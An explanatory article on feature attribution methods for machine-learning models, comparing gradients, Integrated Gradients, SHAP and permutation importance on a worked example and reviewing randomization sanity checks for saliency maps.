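# Sanity checks for feature attribution: when SHAP and Integrated Gradients misrank features

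## What do Integrated Gradients, SHAP and permutation importance compute?

Feature attribution gives each input feature of a machine-learning model a score for its part in the model's output. Features may be the pixels of an image, the words of a question, or a patient's age and blood pressure. People mostly read the scores as an importance ranking, ordered by size. Two of the most common methods, Integrated Gradients (IG) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), date from 2017. IG adds up a network's gradients along a straight line from a reference input to the input being explained. SHAP divides a prediction among the features using a rule from game theory. An older measure, permutation importance, comes from Leo Breiman's 2001 work on random forests. It is the rise in a model's error after shuffling one feature's values across the examples.

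Any of these methods can produce a misleading ranking. Sanity checks for this include randomization tests, which replace a network's learned weights with random numbers, or train it on shuffled labels, to see whether the scores change. To judge whether a score is wrong, we first need to know what it measures. For one simple function of two variables, the methods in common use give six different pairs of scores, each correct for the quantity it measures.

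### Networks as functions

A trained neural network is a function. It takes a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, one for each feature, and returns a number $f(x)$, such as the probability that a borrower will default. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write the standard network as

$$f(x) = W^m \sigma\big(W^{m-1}\sigma(\cdots \sigma(W^1 x + b^1)\cdots) + b^{m-1}\big) + b^m,$$

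where training has set the numbers in each $W$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Often it is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The formula is complete and almost useless to a reader, because a network has far too many weights for anyone to see in them which features count. An attribution replaces it with $d$ scores. As Wang and colleagues point out, this leaves $d$ unknowns and only one prediction to account for, so infinitely many lists of scores would fit. Something other than the prediction has to pick one.

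Scores can be local or global. A local score describes how a feature affects one prediction, such as the refusal of an applicant, while a global score describes how much the model depends on that feature across a whole dataset. The two can differ, as when a rare medical condition determines the prediction for the few patients who have it but has almost no effect on average.

The example from here on is

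$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2\, x_2,$$

at the input $(1, 1)$, where $f = 1$. When a method needs a dataset, let both features vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1, and let the true outcome equal $f(x)$ exactly, so that the model is perfect. No quirk of training can then explain a difference between the scores.

### Why people want a ranking

Engineers want feature attributions for debugging. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced IG, applied it to a network that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for. Sensible words such as "how many" scored highly for numeric questions, but the name "charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no question. In a chemistry network, several atoms of one molecule received identical scores although they had different neighbours. A flaw in the architecture caused this by making all atoms of the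 same type, with the same number of bonds of each kind, contribute identically.

In the sciences, the ranking is often itself the finding. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) ranks molecular and compositional features by SHAP in three kinds of model, then merges the lists into a consensus ranking. *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Donor Kidney Discard* (2026) reports the top ten features of each model. According to *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024), scientists usually care about the process that generated the data and use the model as a stand-in for it. Drawing conclusions about that process requires a further step beyond ranking the features.

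Auditors want to know whether a model uses something it should not. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) studied COMPAS, a proprietary score of the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They could not inspect the model, so they took a large class of models that predict the COMPAS score well and measured how much any of them could depend on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and stand-ins for them are probably not the dominant factors in the score. Banks have a related need when they must explain why they refused a loan. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), writing from Wells Fargo, mention this use of Shapley scores in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*.

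### The gradient, and gradient times input

The simplest local score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes and the others stay put:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1} = 2x_1x_2, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2} = x_1^2.$$

At $(1,1)$ this gives $(2, 1)$. Raising $x_1$ from 1 to 1.01 increases the output by about 0.02, and the same step in $x_2$ increases it by 0.01.

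A common variant multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. Both inputs are 1 here, so the scores are again $(2, 1)$. Setting either feature to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the estimate is right for $x_2$ but twice too large for $x_1$. The error arises because the estimate applies the slope at $x_1 = 1$ over the whole distance to zero, while the curve $x_1^2$ gets flatter as $x_1$ decreases.

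Gradients can miss a feature's contribution entirely where the function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-variable network $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$, the gradient and gradient times input are both zero, although $x$ is the only feature and setting it to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

### Integrated Gradients

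IG deals with flat stretches by collecting gradients over a whole journey. It needs a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of signal. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for vision models and an all-zero vector for text. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

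As $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, the point inside the brackets moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the factor in front is the change in the feature's value from baseline to input.

For the example, take the baseline $(0,0)$. The line consists of the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the gradient is $(2\alpha^2, \alpha^2)$. So

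$$\text{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 2\alpha^2\, d\alpha = \tfrac{2}{3}, \qquad \text{IG}_2 = \int_0^1 \alpha^2\, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

For the one-variable network that levels off, Integrated Gradients gives a score of 1, because the network's output rises over the first half of the path from 0 to 2.

For a real network, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 points enough to come within 5%, and they advise checking that the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. In the example, where the scores should add up to 1, their formula gives 1.076 with 20 points, which is off by more than 5%, and 1.005 with 300. Integrated Gradients also needs gradients, so it does not work on models made of decision trees, whose output jumps from one level to another.

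### Shapley values

SHAP rests on an idea that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing out the proceeds of a joint venture. Let $v(S)$ be what a group $S$ of players achieves without the others. Bring the players in one at a time, note how much $v$ rises as each arrives, and average over every possible order of arrival. For $d$ players the average comes to

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

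where $N$ is the full set and $|S|$ the size of the group already present.

To apply Shapley values to a model, we treat its features as the players and must choose what it means for a feature to be absent. One option is to set absent features to their baseline values. With the baseline $(0,0)$, the example has $v = 0$ for no features, $f(1,0) = 0$ for $x_1$ alone, $f(0,1) = 0$ for $x_2$ alone, and $f(1,1) = 1$ for both. Whichever feature is added last gets credit for the whole increase. Each feature is last in one of the two orders, so the Shapley values are $(1/2, 1/2)$.

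IG, from the same baseline, gave $(2/3, 1/3)$. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) explains the difference using a box with the baseline at one corner and the input at the opposite corner. IG follows the diagonal, increasing all features together, and the squared feature contributes twice as much as the plain one at every point. The Shapley calculation follows the edges, switching one feature fully on at a time, and averages over the routes. It treats the two features alike because it only uses feature values of 0 and 1, which squaring doesn't change.

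IG and the Shapley calculation often agree. Feng and colleagues proved that they coincide when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature or a plain product of features. They differ for terms such as $x_1x_2^2$, for which the paper derives both formulas, and for $\max(x_1, x_2)$, which arises naturally in ReLU networks. They can differ widely for the minimum of two features. At $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ with a zero baseline, IG gives the entire output to $x_1$, because it is the smaller value all along the straight path from the baseline, while the Shapley calculation gives half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues, who worked out this case, called the choice between the answers somewhat subjective. In simulations with fitted ReLU networks, Feng and colleagues found the differences "not excessively big" and recommended choosing by convenience. This suggests that the scores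 are similar in size, but even a small difference can swap the ranks of two features with close scores. The simulations also covered only two made-up functions, with five and eight features.

### SHAP and its background data

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, kept Shapley's formula and changed the meaning of absence. An absent feature is now an unknown one, and $v(S)$ is the prediction to expect when only the features in $S$ are known:

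$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

This expectation is hard to compute, so they proposed a shortcut that treats the features as independent. In practice the software keeps the known features fixed, fills in the unknown ones from a set of background examples, and averages the predictions:

$$v(S) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f\big(x_S,\, b^{(k)}_{\bar S}\big),$$

with $b^{(1)}, \dots, b^{(n)}$ the background data and $\bar S$ the features outside $S$. The kidney study, for instance, used its training observations as background. The exact definition is conditional SHAP and the shortcut marginal SHAP, and they can disagree badly when features are correlated.

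In the example the features are independent, so the distinction does not arise. With uniform background data on $[0,1]$, the average of $x_1^2$ is $1/3$ and the average of $x_2$ is $1/2$. With nothing known, the expected prediction is $1/3 \times 1/2 = 1/6$. Knowing that $x_1 = 1$ lifts it to $1/2$, knowing that $x_2 = 1$ lifts it to $1/3$, and knowing both gives 1. Averaging over the two orders,

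$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{6}) + (1 - \tfrac{1}{3})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(\tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{6}) + (1 - \tfrac{1}{2})\big] = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

The two features no longer tie as they did with the zero baseline, because compared with a typical example, $x_1 = 1$ triples its factor in the product (from $1/3$ to 1), while $x_2 = 1$ only doubles its own.

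At the input $(0.6, 1)$, SHAP's ranking reverses. Its attributions are now about $(0.02, 0.17)$, which puts $x_2$ far ahead. SHAP attributes little to $x_1$ because $0.6^2 = 0.36$ is close to $1/3$, the average of $x_1^2$. IG from the zero baseline gives $(0.24, 0.12)$ at the same input, which ranks $x_1$ first. The two methods therefore rank the features in opposite orders for the same model and input, and the disagreement is not due to correlated features, sampling error or a badly fitted network.

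The full Shapley sum runs over $2^d$ groups of features, too many to compute for an image or a long record. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed approximations, chiefly Kernel SHAP, which evaluates the model on a sample of groups and estimates the scores by weighted linear regression. A linear model with independent features needs no sampling, because the score of feature $j$ is its weight times its difference from its average, $w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j])$.

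### Completeness, linearity and the unused feature

Both 2017 papers argued for their method mainly from its mathematical properties, and three of these matter most.

Completeness means that the scores add up to the prediction minus the reference prediction. For IG the reference is the output at the baseline, and for SHAP it is the average output:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = f(x) - f(x'), \qquad \sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

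The example satisfies both equations: $2/3 + 1/3 = 1 - 0$ and $1/2 + 1/3 = 1 - 1/6$. The gradient scores add up to 3, which matches neither difference. For IG, completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. For Shapley values, it holds because the changes in $v$ as features are added one at a time, in any order, sum to $v$ of the full group minus $v$ of the empty one.

Linearity means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, $f = a f_1 + b f_2$, then its attribution scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives the example of a voting ensemble, whose attributions should be the weighted sum of its member models' attributions.

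The third property is that a feature the function does not use scores zero. IG satisfies it because the gradient for such a feature is zero all along the line. Shapley values with a fixed baseline, and marginal SHAP, satisfy it because adding the feature never changes $v$. Conditional SHAP can violate this property.

These properties gave researchers a way to judge attribution methods even though nobody knows the true importance of a pixel. Sundararajan and colleagues considered deleting the top-scoring pixels and measuring the drop in output, but the altered image is unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may cause the drop. They reported that every experiment they could think of failed to separate faults of the method from faults of the model and side effects of altering the data. Proving that a method has certain properties avoids this problem. Completeness also lets people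 read scores as shares of a total. For one molecule, the same paper reported that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs −3%.

The properties seemed to single out one right answer. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that among methods that follow a single path from baseline to input, only IG's straight line always gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values. Lundberg and Lee stated that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: completeness (which they call local accuracy), zero scores for missing features, and consistency, which means that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

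IG and SHAP can each have a uniqueness theorem because each theorem is limited in scope. The result for IG covers only methods that use a single path. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced IG, acknowledges that averaging over several paths, as the Shapley calculation does, meets the same requirements. The result for SHAP takes $v$ as given, and Sundararajan and Najmi object that versions of SHAP differ in their choice of $v$. They also found that the theorem lacks a necessary condition. Lundberg and Lee had dropped the requirement that interchangeable features receive equal scores, believing that it followed from the other conditions, but it does not. In the example, a rule that always adds $x_1$ first and $x_2$ second, starting from the zero baseline, gives $(0, 1)$. That rule satisfies all three stated conditions, though nobody would want to use it. The theorem holds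 once the equal-scores requirement is restored, but it still does not determine whether to use SHAP with a zero baseline, SHAP with uniform background data, or IG.

Lundberg and Lee also argued from human intuition. They told 52 people about three men who shared a $5 prize for the best score among them. The men had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and the participants were asked how to divide the credit. Shapley's rule gives $3, $2 and nothing. The most common answer agreed with SHAP much better than with the rival methods tested, as did the answers of 30 people to a puzzle about fever and cough. This is evidence that Shapley's rule matches how people divide credit when they can see the whole function. People can't see the whole function of a network with thousands of inputs, and the study did not test whether they read a SHAP ranking of such a model correctly.

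### From local scores to a global ranking

SHAP scores are local, but most published SHAP rankings are global. The usual recipe, in the notation of Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, averages the sizes of the local scores over $m$ examples:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} |\varphi_{ij}|,$$

where $\varphi_{ij}$ is the SHAP value of feature $j$ for example $i$. The absolute value is necessary because positive and negative scores cancel. In the worked example, the plain average of each feature's SHAP values over the uniform data is exactly zero. With the absolute value the averages are about 0.128 for $x_1$ and 0.083 for $x_2$. The price is that the sign disappears, so the ranking no longer shows whether a high value of a feature raises the prediction or lowers it.

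Both the nanoparticle study and the kidney study rank features by mean absolute SHAP over test examples that the models had not trained on. The kidney study adds confidence intervals from 2,000 resamplings of the test set. These intervals reflect uncertainty about which examples ended up in the test set, but not about whether mean absolute SHAP is the right quantity to rank by.

### Permutation importance

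Permutation importance is global from the start, and it uses something that neither IG nor SHAP uses: the true outcome $Y$. Choose a loss $L$, such as the squared error. Measure the model's average loss, shuffle the values of feature $j$ across the examples, measure again, and subtract. Ewald and colleagues write it as

$$\text{PI}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(Y, f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j})\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(Y, f(X)\big)\big],$$

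where $\tilde X_j$ is the shuffled feature and $X_{-j}$ stands for all the others. Shuffling keeps the feature's overall spread of values and cuts its tie to the outcome and to the other features. The model stays as it is, with no retraining.

Two examples are enough to see the mechanism. Take $(1, 1)$ with outcome 1 and $(0.5, 1)$ with outcome 0.25. Swap their $x_1$ values, and the model predicts 0.25 where the outcome is 1 and 1 where it is 0.25, so the squared error on each goes from 0 to about 0.56. Over the whole uniform dataset the averages are

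$$\text{PI}_1 = \mathbb{E}[X_2^2]\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde X_1^2 - X_1^2)^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{8}{45} \approx 0.059,$$

$$\text{PI}_2 = \mathbb{E}[X_1^4]\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde X_2 - X_2)^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{5}\cdot\tfrac{1}{6} \approx 0.033.$$

Fisher and colleagues prefer the ratio of the two losses to their difference, and call this ratio model reliance. A value of 1 means no reliance, and a value of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the loss. The ratio is undefined for a perfect model because the original loss is zero. If the outcome carried random noise with a variance of 0.01, the differences would stay the same and the ratios would be about 6.9 and 4.3. Fisher and colleagues also average over all possible pairs of examples, whereas Breiman used a single random shuffle. A common compromise is to repeat the shuffle. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment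 Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), a study of cooperation experiments, does so 30 times per feature. It reports both permutation importance and SHAP and treats them as complementary, using permutation importance to measure what a feature adds to predictive performance on new data and SHAP to measure how far and in which direction the feature's value moves the prediction.

To see the difference between those two, suppose the model also uses a third feature that has no bearing on the outcome. It computes $x_1^2x_2 + 0.5\,(x_3 - 0.5)$ while the outcome is still $x_1^2x_2$, and $x_3$ is uniform and independent like the other features. The mean absolute SHAP value of $x_3$ is 0.125, almost level with $x_1$ and well above $x_2$. Its permutation importance is exactly zero, because a shuffled $x_3$ adds as much error to the predictions as the original did. Permutation importance therefore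 gives the right answer to a scientist who wants to know what the outcome depends on, but the wrong one to an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses $x_3$. SHAP gives the auditor the right answer and the scientist the wrong one. This problem doesn't arise in the COMPAS audit, because the outcome there was the COMPAS score itself.

### Misleading for which question?

| Score for $x_1^2x_2$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Quantity measured |
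|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at $(1,1)$ | 2 | 1 | Change in output per unit of a very small change in the feature |
| Gradient times input at $(1,1)$ | 2 | 1 | First-order estimate of the drop if the feature went to zero |
| IG at $(1,1)$, zero baseline | 2/3 | 1/3 | Share of the rise from $f(0,0)$ as all features grow together |
| Shapley at $(1,1)$, zero baseline | 1/2 | 1/2 | Share of the same rise as features switch on one at a time |
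| SHAP at $(1,1)$, uniform background | 1/2 | 1/3 | Share of the gap between this prediction and the average one |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.128 | 0.083 | Typical size of a SHAP value over the data |
| Permutation importance | 0.059 | 0.033 | Rise in squared error when the feature loses its tie to the outcome |

Whether $x_1$ matters twice as much as $x_2$, one and a half times as much, or the same depends on what we want to know, so we can't say which row is correct without specifying that. If we can change one feature slightly and want the output to rise, the gradient is the right guide, and we should pick $x_1$. If we are worried about losing one of the features altogether, the equal scores are right, because the output falls to zero either way.

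Sarpong and Commey's (2026) survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, concludes that every attribution method relies on assumptions. Each method fixes choices such as what it means for a feature to be absent, what to compare with and which path to follow, and its scores are meaningful only relative to those choices. Global measures also depend on such choices. One of them, SAGE, uses Shapley's formula to divide a model's predictive power, instead of its prediction, among the features. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) warns that variants of SAGE estimate different quantities and need different interpretations.

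So a ranking misleads only with respect to a stated question, and published work often leaves the question unstated or changes it between the method and the conclusion. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values close to zero as meaning that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's survival result. At the input $(0.6, 1)$, the SHAP value of $x_1$ is also close to zero, at 0.02, but raising $x_1$ from 0.6 to 1 nearly triples the output.

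## What do the randomization tests check, and which methods pass?

Feature attribution scores have to depend on the model to answer any question about it. If a method gives nearly the same scores for a trained network and one with random weights, the scores don't reflect what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of this requirement. The model randomization test randomizes the network's weights, and the data randomization test trains the network on shuffled labels.

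"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" applied the tests to saliency maps, which show feature attributions for an image as a picture with one score per pixel. The plain gradient passed and two popular methods failed. IG's results were mixed, and the part that went badly is the part people use to rank features.

### Replacing the learned weights

The model randomization test starts with a trained network, an image and the saliency map for one class. We replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers, then recompute the map and measure its similarity to the original. We then randomize the next layer down as well, and continue towards the input until every layer is random. Adebayo and colleagues call this cascading randomization. They also randomized one layer at a time, keeping the others as trained, to find out which layers a map depends on.

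Gradient attribution gives a good result for the linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Its scores are the gradient $(w_1, w_2)$, so any change in the weights changes the scores.

The largest network in the main experiments was Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs and randomized in 17 stages. The experiments also used two kinds of small network, one convolutional (it slides small filters across the image) and one fully connected. Both were trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. On MNIST, the convolutional network reached a test accuracy of 99.2% and the fully connected one 98.7%. Drawing the random weights from a truncated normal distribution or a uniform one made no difference.

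The tests used four metrics to measure the similarity of two maps. Two are Spearman rank correlations, which equal 1 when two rankings have the same order, about 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other. The signed version ranks pixels from the most positive score to the most negative, and the absolute version ranks them by absolute score, as an importance ranking does. Of the other two metrics, the structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and the HOG measure (histogram of oriented gradients) compares the directions of edges.

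Comparing real maps for 50 ImageNet images with pure noise gives a baseline for the four measures. All four were within 0.005 of zero for the gradient, gradient times input and IG, so values well above zero reflect structure that two maps share.

### Shuffling the labels

The data randomization test compares a network trained on the correct labels with one trained on the same images with shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 may be labeled 8. Shuffling destroys the connection between image and label, so the second network can only memorize. Adebayo and colleagues trained it until it matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images, while its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing.

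The high training accuracy matters because a network that had failed to learn the shuffled labels might return almost the same output for every image, and its maps would differ from the originals for that uninteresting reason. A network that has memorized the labels responds strongly to its inputs, but those responses have nothing to do with what a 3 looks like.

The paper gives a medical example. Suppose we assign diagnoses to CT scans at random, retrain the model, and get the same saliency maps as before. Those maps can't have explained anything about how a scan relates to the correct diagnosis. The label-shuffling experiments used only MNIST and Fashion MNIST, so their evidence is narrower than the evidence from random weights.

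### Which methods passed

The gradient passed both tests. Its maps changed as more of the network's weights were randomized, and they changed substantially when the labels were shuffled. The maps from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the image, also changed in both tests.

Grad-CAM passed too. It uses the output of the last convolutional layer, a stack of coarse grids that each mark where in the image some pattern occurs. It multiplies each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid's values, adds the grids up, and sets negative values to zero. Randomizing the model's weights changed the maps, and training on shuffled labels broke them into disconnected patches.

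Guided Backpropagation failed. It computes the gradient by the usual backward pass but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU. Its maps are sharp and attractive, but they did not change however much of the network was random, in any architecture or dataset. In one example, a network estimated a child's age from a bone X-ray, and its map was almost indistinguishable from the map produced by a copy with completely random weights. On shuffled labels, the maps changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and a reader could easily have taken them for sensible explanations.

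Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map pixel by pixel, also failed. The Grad-CAM map responds to the weights, but it is coarse and only determines which regions are bright. The fine detail comes from the Guided Backpropagation map.

IG and gradient times input gave mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline remained visible after several stages of randomization. The absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG also reflected this similarity, but the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Shuffling the labels had a similar effect, with many scores changing sign while the shape of the digit stayed clear.

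The absolute correlation is the relevant measure for an importance ranking. By that measure, IG kept part of its ranking after randomization erased what the network had learned.

### Why Integrated Gradients keeps its ranking

IG multiplies each feature's average gradient by the feature's distance from the baseline, $x_i - x_i'$. Only the gradient depends on the network's weights. If the distances vary much more from feature to feature than the gradients do, the distances determine most of the ranking, whatever the weights are.

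Three features are enough to see this. Take the input $(10, 1, 0.1)$ with a zero baseline, and two unrelated sets of random gradients:

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Gradients, network A | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| Scores, network A | 5 | −0.8 | 0.06 |
| Gradients, network B | −0.7 | 0.4 | −0.9 |
| Scores, network B | −7 | 0.4 | −0.09 |

Ranked by size, the features have the order $x_1, x_2, x_3$ in both networks, so the absolute rank correlation is 1. Ranked with signs, the order is $x_1, x_3, x_2$ in network A and the reverse in network B, so the correlation is −1. Across many random networks, the signed correlation averages zero because each gradient is as likely to be negative as positive. The absolute order of $x_1$ and $x_2$ changes only if the gradient of $x_2$ is more than ten times as large as that of $x_1$. The gradients alone are not stable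 in this way, and when they are ranked by size, their correlation between the two networks is −0.5.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the same experiment on ImageNet photographs. They multiplied each image by two independent sets of random numbers in place of gradients and compared the products. The image dominated the products even when the random numbers changed drastically. They concluded that methods close to gradient times input could mostly be returning the input, since real gradients often look like noise.

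Digits on a black background are an extreme case. With a black baseline, every background pixel is at distance zero from the baseline, so it scores zero whatever the weights. Every digit pixel with a nonzero gradient then outranks the whole background, whether or not the network is trained. *A Note about* (2018), a reply to an earlier paper from the same group, objects that these shared zeros raise the rank correlation by themselves. A different baseline would also change which pixels score zero.

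For a linear model, the distance factor can be written out exactly. The gradient is $w$ everywhere on the path, so

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 w_i\, d\alpha = (x_i - x_i')\,w_i .$$

The formula for IG on a linear model in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" mistakenly includes an extra factor of one half. Completeness requires the scores to add up to $f(x) - f(x') = \sum_i w_i(x_i - x_i')$, but with the extra factor they add up to half that. The error doesn't affect the argument, because halving every score doesn't change the ranking. When a linear model's weights are random, its gradient is white noise, while IG gives a noisy version of the input image.

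### Saliency maps and edge detectors

An edge detector marks places where an image's brightness changes sharply, without using a model or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps from Inception v3, and the two looked strikingly similar, especially for Guided Backpropagation and its variants. Edges usually include the object's outline, so an edge map also appears to highlight the parts of the image the classifier used. People who know that the picture shows a bird will tend to accept a sharp outline of a bird as an explanation.

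The same paper includes an analysis of a very small network that shows where the edges come from. The network slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU, and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby ReLUs are active. Within a flat region they are all in the same state, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge the states differ, so the gradient varies.

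A single row of pixels shows the effect. Let the brightness be 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, continuing unchanged on both sides. The filter multiplies a pixel's left neighbour by 0.5, the pixel itself by −0.8 and its right neighbour by 0.6, and adds the three. This gives 0.3 in the dark area and 1.5 in the bright one. The last dark pixel gives 2.7, and the first bright pixel gives −0.5, which the ReLU turns into zero. Working out the gradient of the total with respect to each of the six pixels, we get

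$$0.3,\quad 0.3,\quad -0.2,\quad 1.1,\quad -0.3,\quad 0.3 .$$

Only the three pixels around the edge stand out, even though the filter weights are arbitrary and untrained. Another filter would give different values, so a gradient can pass the randomization test and still highlight edges. The convolutional architecture produces part of a saliency map before any training.

### Why modified backward passes ignore the later layers

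The ordinary gradient is a product of matrices, one per layer, taken from the network's output back to its input. Positive and negative entries partly cancel in this product, in a pattern that depends on every layer. Guided Backpropagation and several related methods remove negative values during the backward pass, which makes the attribution map less noisy but also removes much of this dependence.

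According to *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018), Guided Backpropagation and an older method, DeconvNet, essentially recover part of the input image, and what they recover is unrelated to the network's decision. This could explain what remains in Guided Backpropagation's maps after randomization. Adebayo and colleagues note that the theory covers networks with random Gaussian weights under certain conditions, which fits what they saw in the bone X-rays.

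*When Explanations Lie* (2019) proves that if the matrices in a chain of backward steps have no negative entries, the columns of their product converge to a single direction as layers are added, apart from certain exceptions that the theorem lists. In the limit, the later layers can change only the overall size of the scores. One example is the rule in layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) that keeps only positive contributions. LRP divides the network's output among the units layer by layer, according to their contributions. In the proof, each additional layer replaces the columns with sums of non-negative multiples of the old columns. These sums can't point further apart than the old columns did, so the smallest cosine between any two columns never falls. Since a cosine can't exceed 1, the smallest cosine must settle at some value, which the rest of the proof shows is 1 outside the listed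 exceptions.

The convergence can be fast. Suppose each layer has two units, A and B. In each backward step, A passes 0.6 of its score to A in the layer below and 0.4 to B, while B passes 0.3 to A and 0.7 to B. After four steps, the result is $(0.433, 0.567)$ if all the score starts at A and $(0.425, 0.575)$ if it all starts at B, so four layers almost erase the difference between the starting points. If we make the 0.3 negative, the same starting points lead to $(-0.15, 0.32)$ and $(-0.24, -0.07)$, which rank the two inputs in opposite orders by absolute value.

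Tests on object detectors, which locate and name objects in an image, give some support to this account. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) scored how visibly the maps changed under random weights, for 15 images and three detectors. On Faster R-CNN, Guided Backpropagation scored 1 and IG scored 5. On EfficientDet-D0, both scored 7. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so Guided Backpropagation removes no negative values and acts like the plain gradient. The scores rest on visual judgement, but they indicate that a method's result can also depend on the network.

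### The weight test on newer image networks

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) repeated the weight test on three widely used image classifiers: the convolutional networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. It compared each trained network with a copy whose convolutional and linear layers all had new random weights. Normalization layers and a few parts of the transformer kept their trained values. Each cell below gives the absolute rank correlation followed by the HOG similarity, both averaged over 565 photographs.

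| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.15 / 0.13 | 0.00 / 0.04 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.01 / 0.07 | 0.02 / 0.07 | not tested |
| IG | 0.21 / 0.35 | 0.28 / 0.42 | 0.27 / 0.36 |
| LRP-ε | 0.34 / 0.46 | 0.25 / 0.39 | 0.17 / 0.30 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.08 / 0.87 | constant map | 0.13 / 0.87 |

As in 2018, the gradient and Grad-CAM have the correlations closest to zero, while IG keeps some of its ranking and more of its edges. A correlation between 0.21 and 0.28 still means that most of the ranking changed. IG probably keeps less of its ranking on photographs than on digits because few pixels in a photograph are exactly black.

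Kernel SHAP had not been part of the 2018 experiments. On VGG-16, its rankings changed almost completely, but the edges in its maps hardly changed. Kernel SHAP scored superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels, instead of single pixels. The software cuts the image into superpixels before it runs the network, so the outlines are the same for any weights, and anyone judging the maps by eye would see the same shapes from a trained and a random network. On ResNet-50, the output of the random copy no longer depended on the superpixels, so every patch received the same score. The paper counts the similarity of such a constant map as zero by convention.

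The same paper examines where the dependence on the weights disappears. It describes a backward pass as many weighted routes from the output to the pixels, and measures how much the routes differ between two networks. Randomizing the weights changed the routes about as much as possible, even for an LRP rule whose maps on ViT-B/16 before and after randomization still had a rank correlation of 0.45. Adding up the changed routes at each pixel gave a similar map. The paper states that this similarity does not make the map fit for debugging a model.

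### Rankings of weather variables

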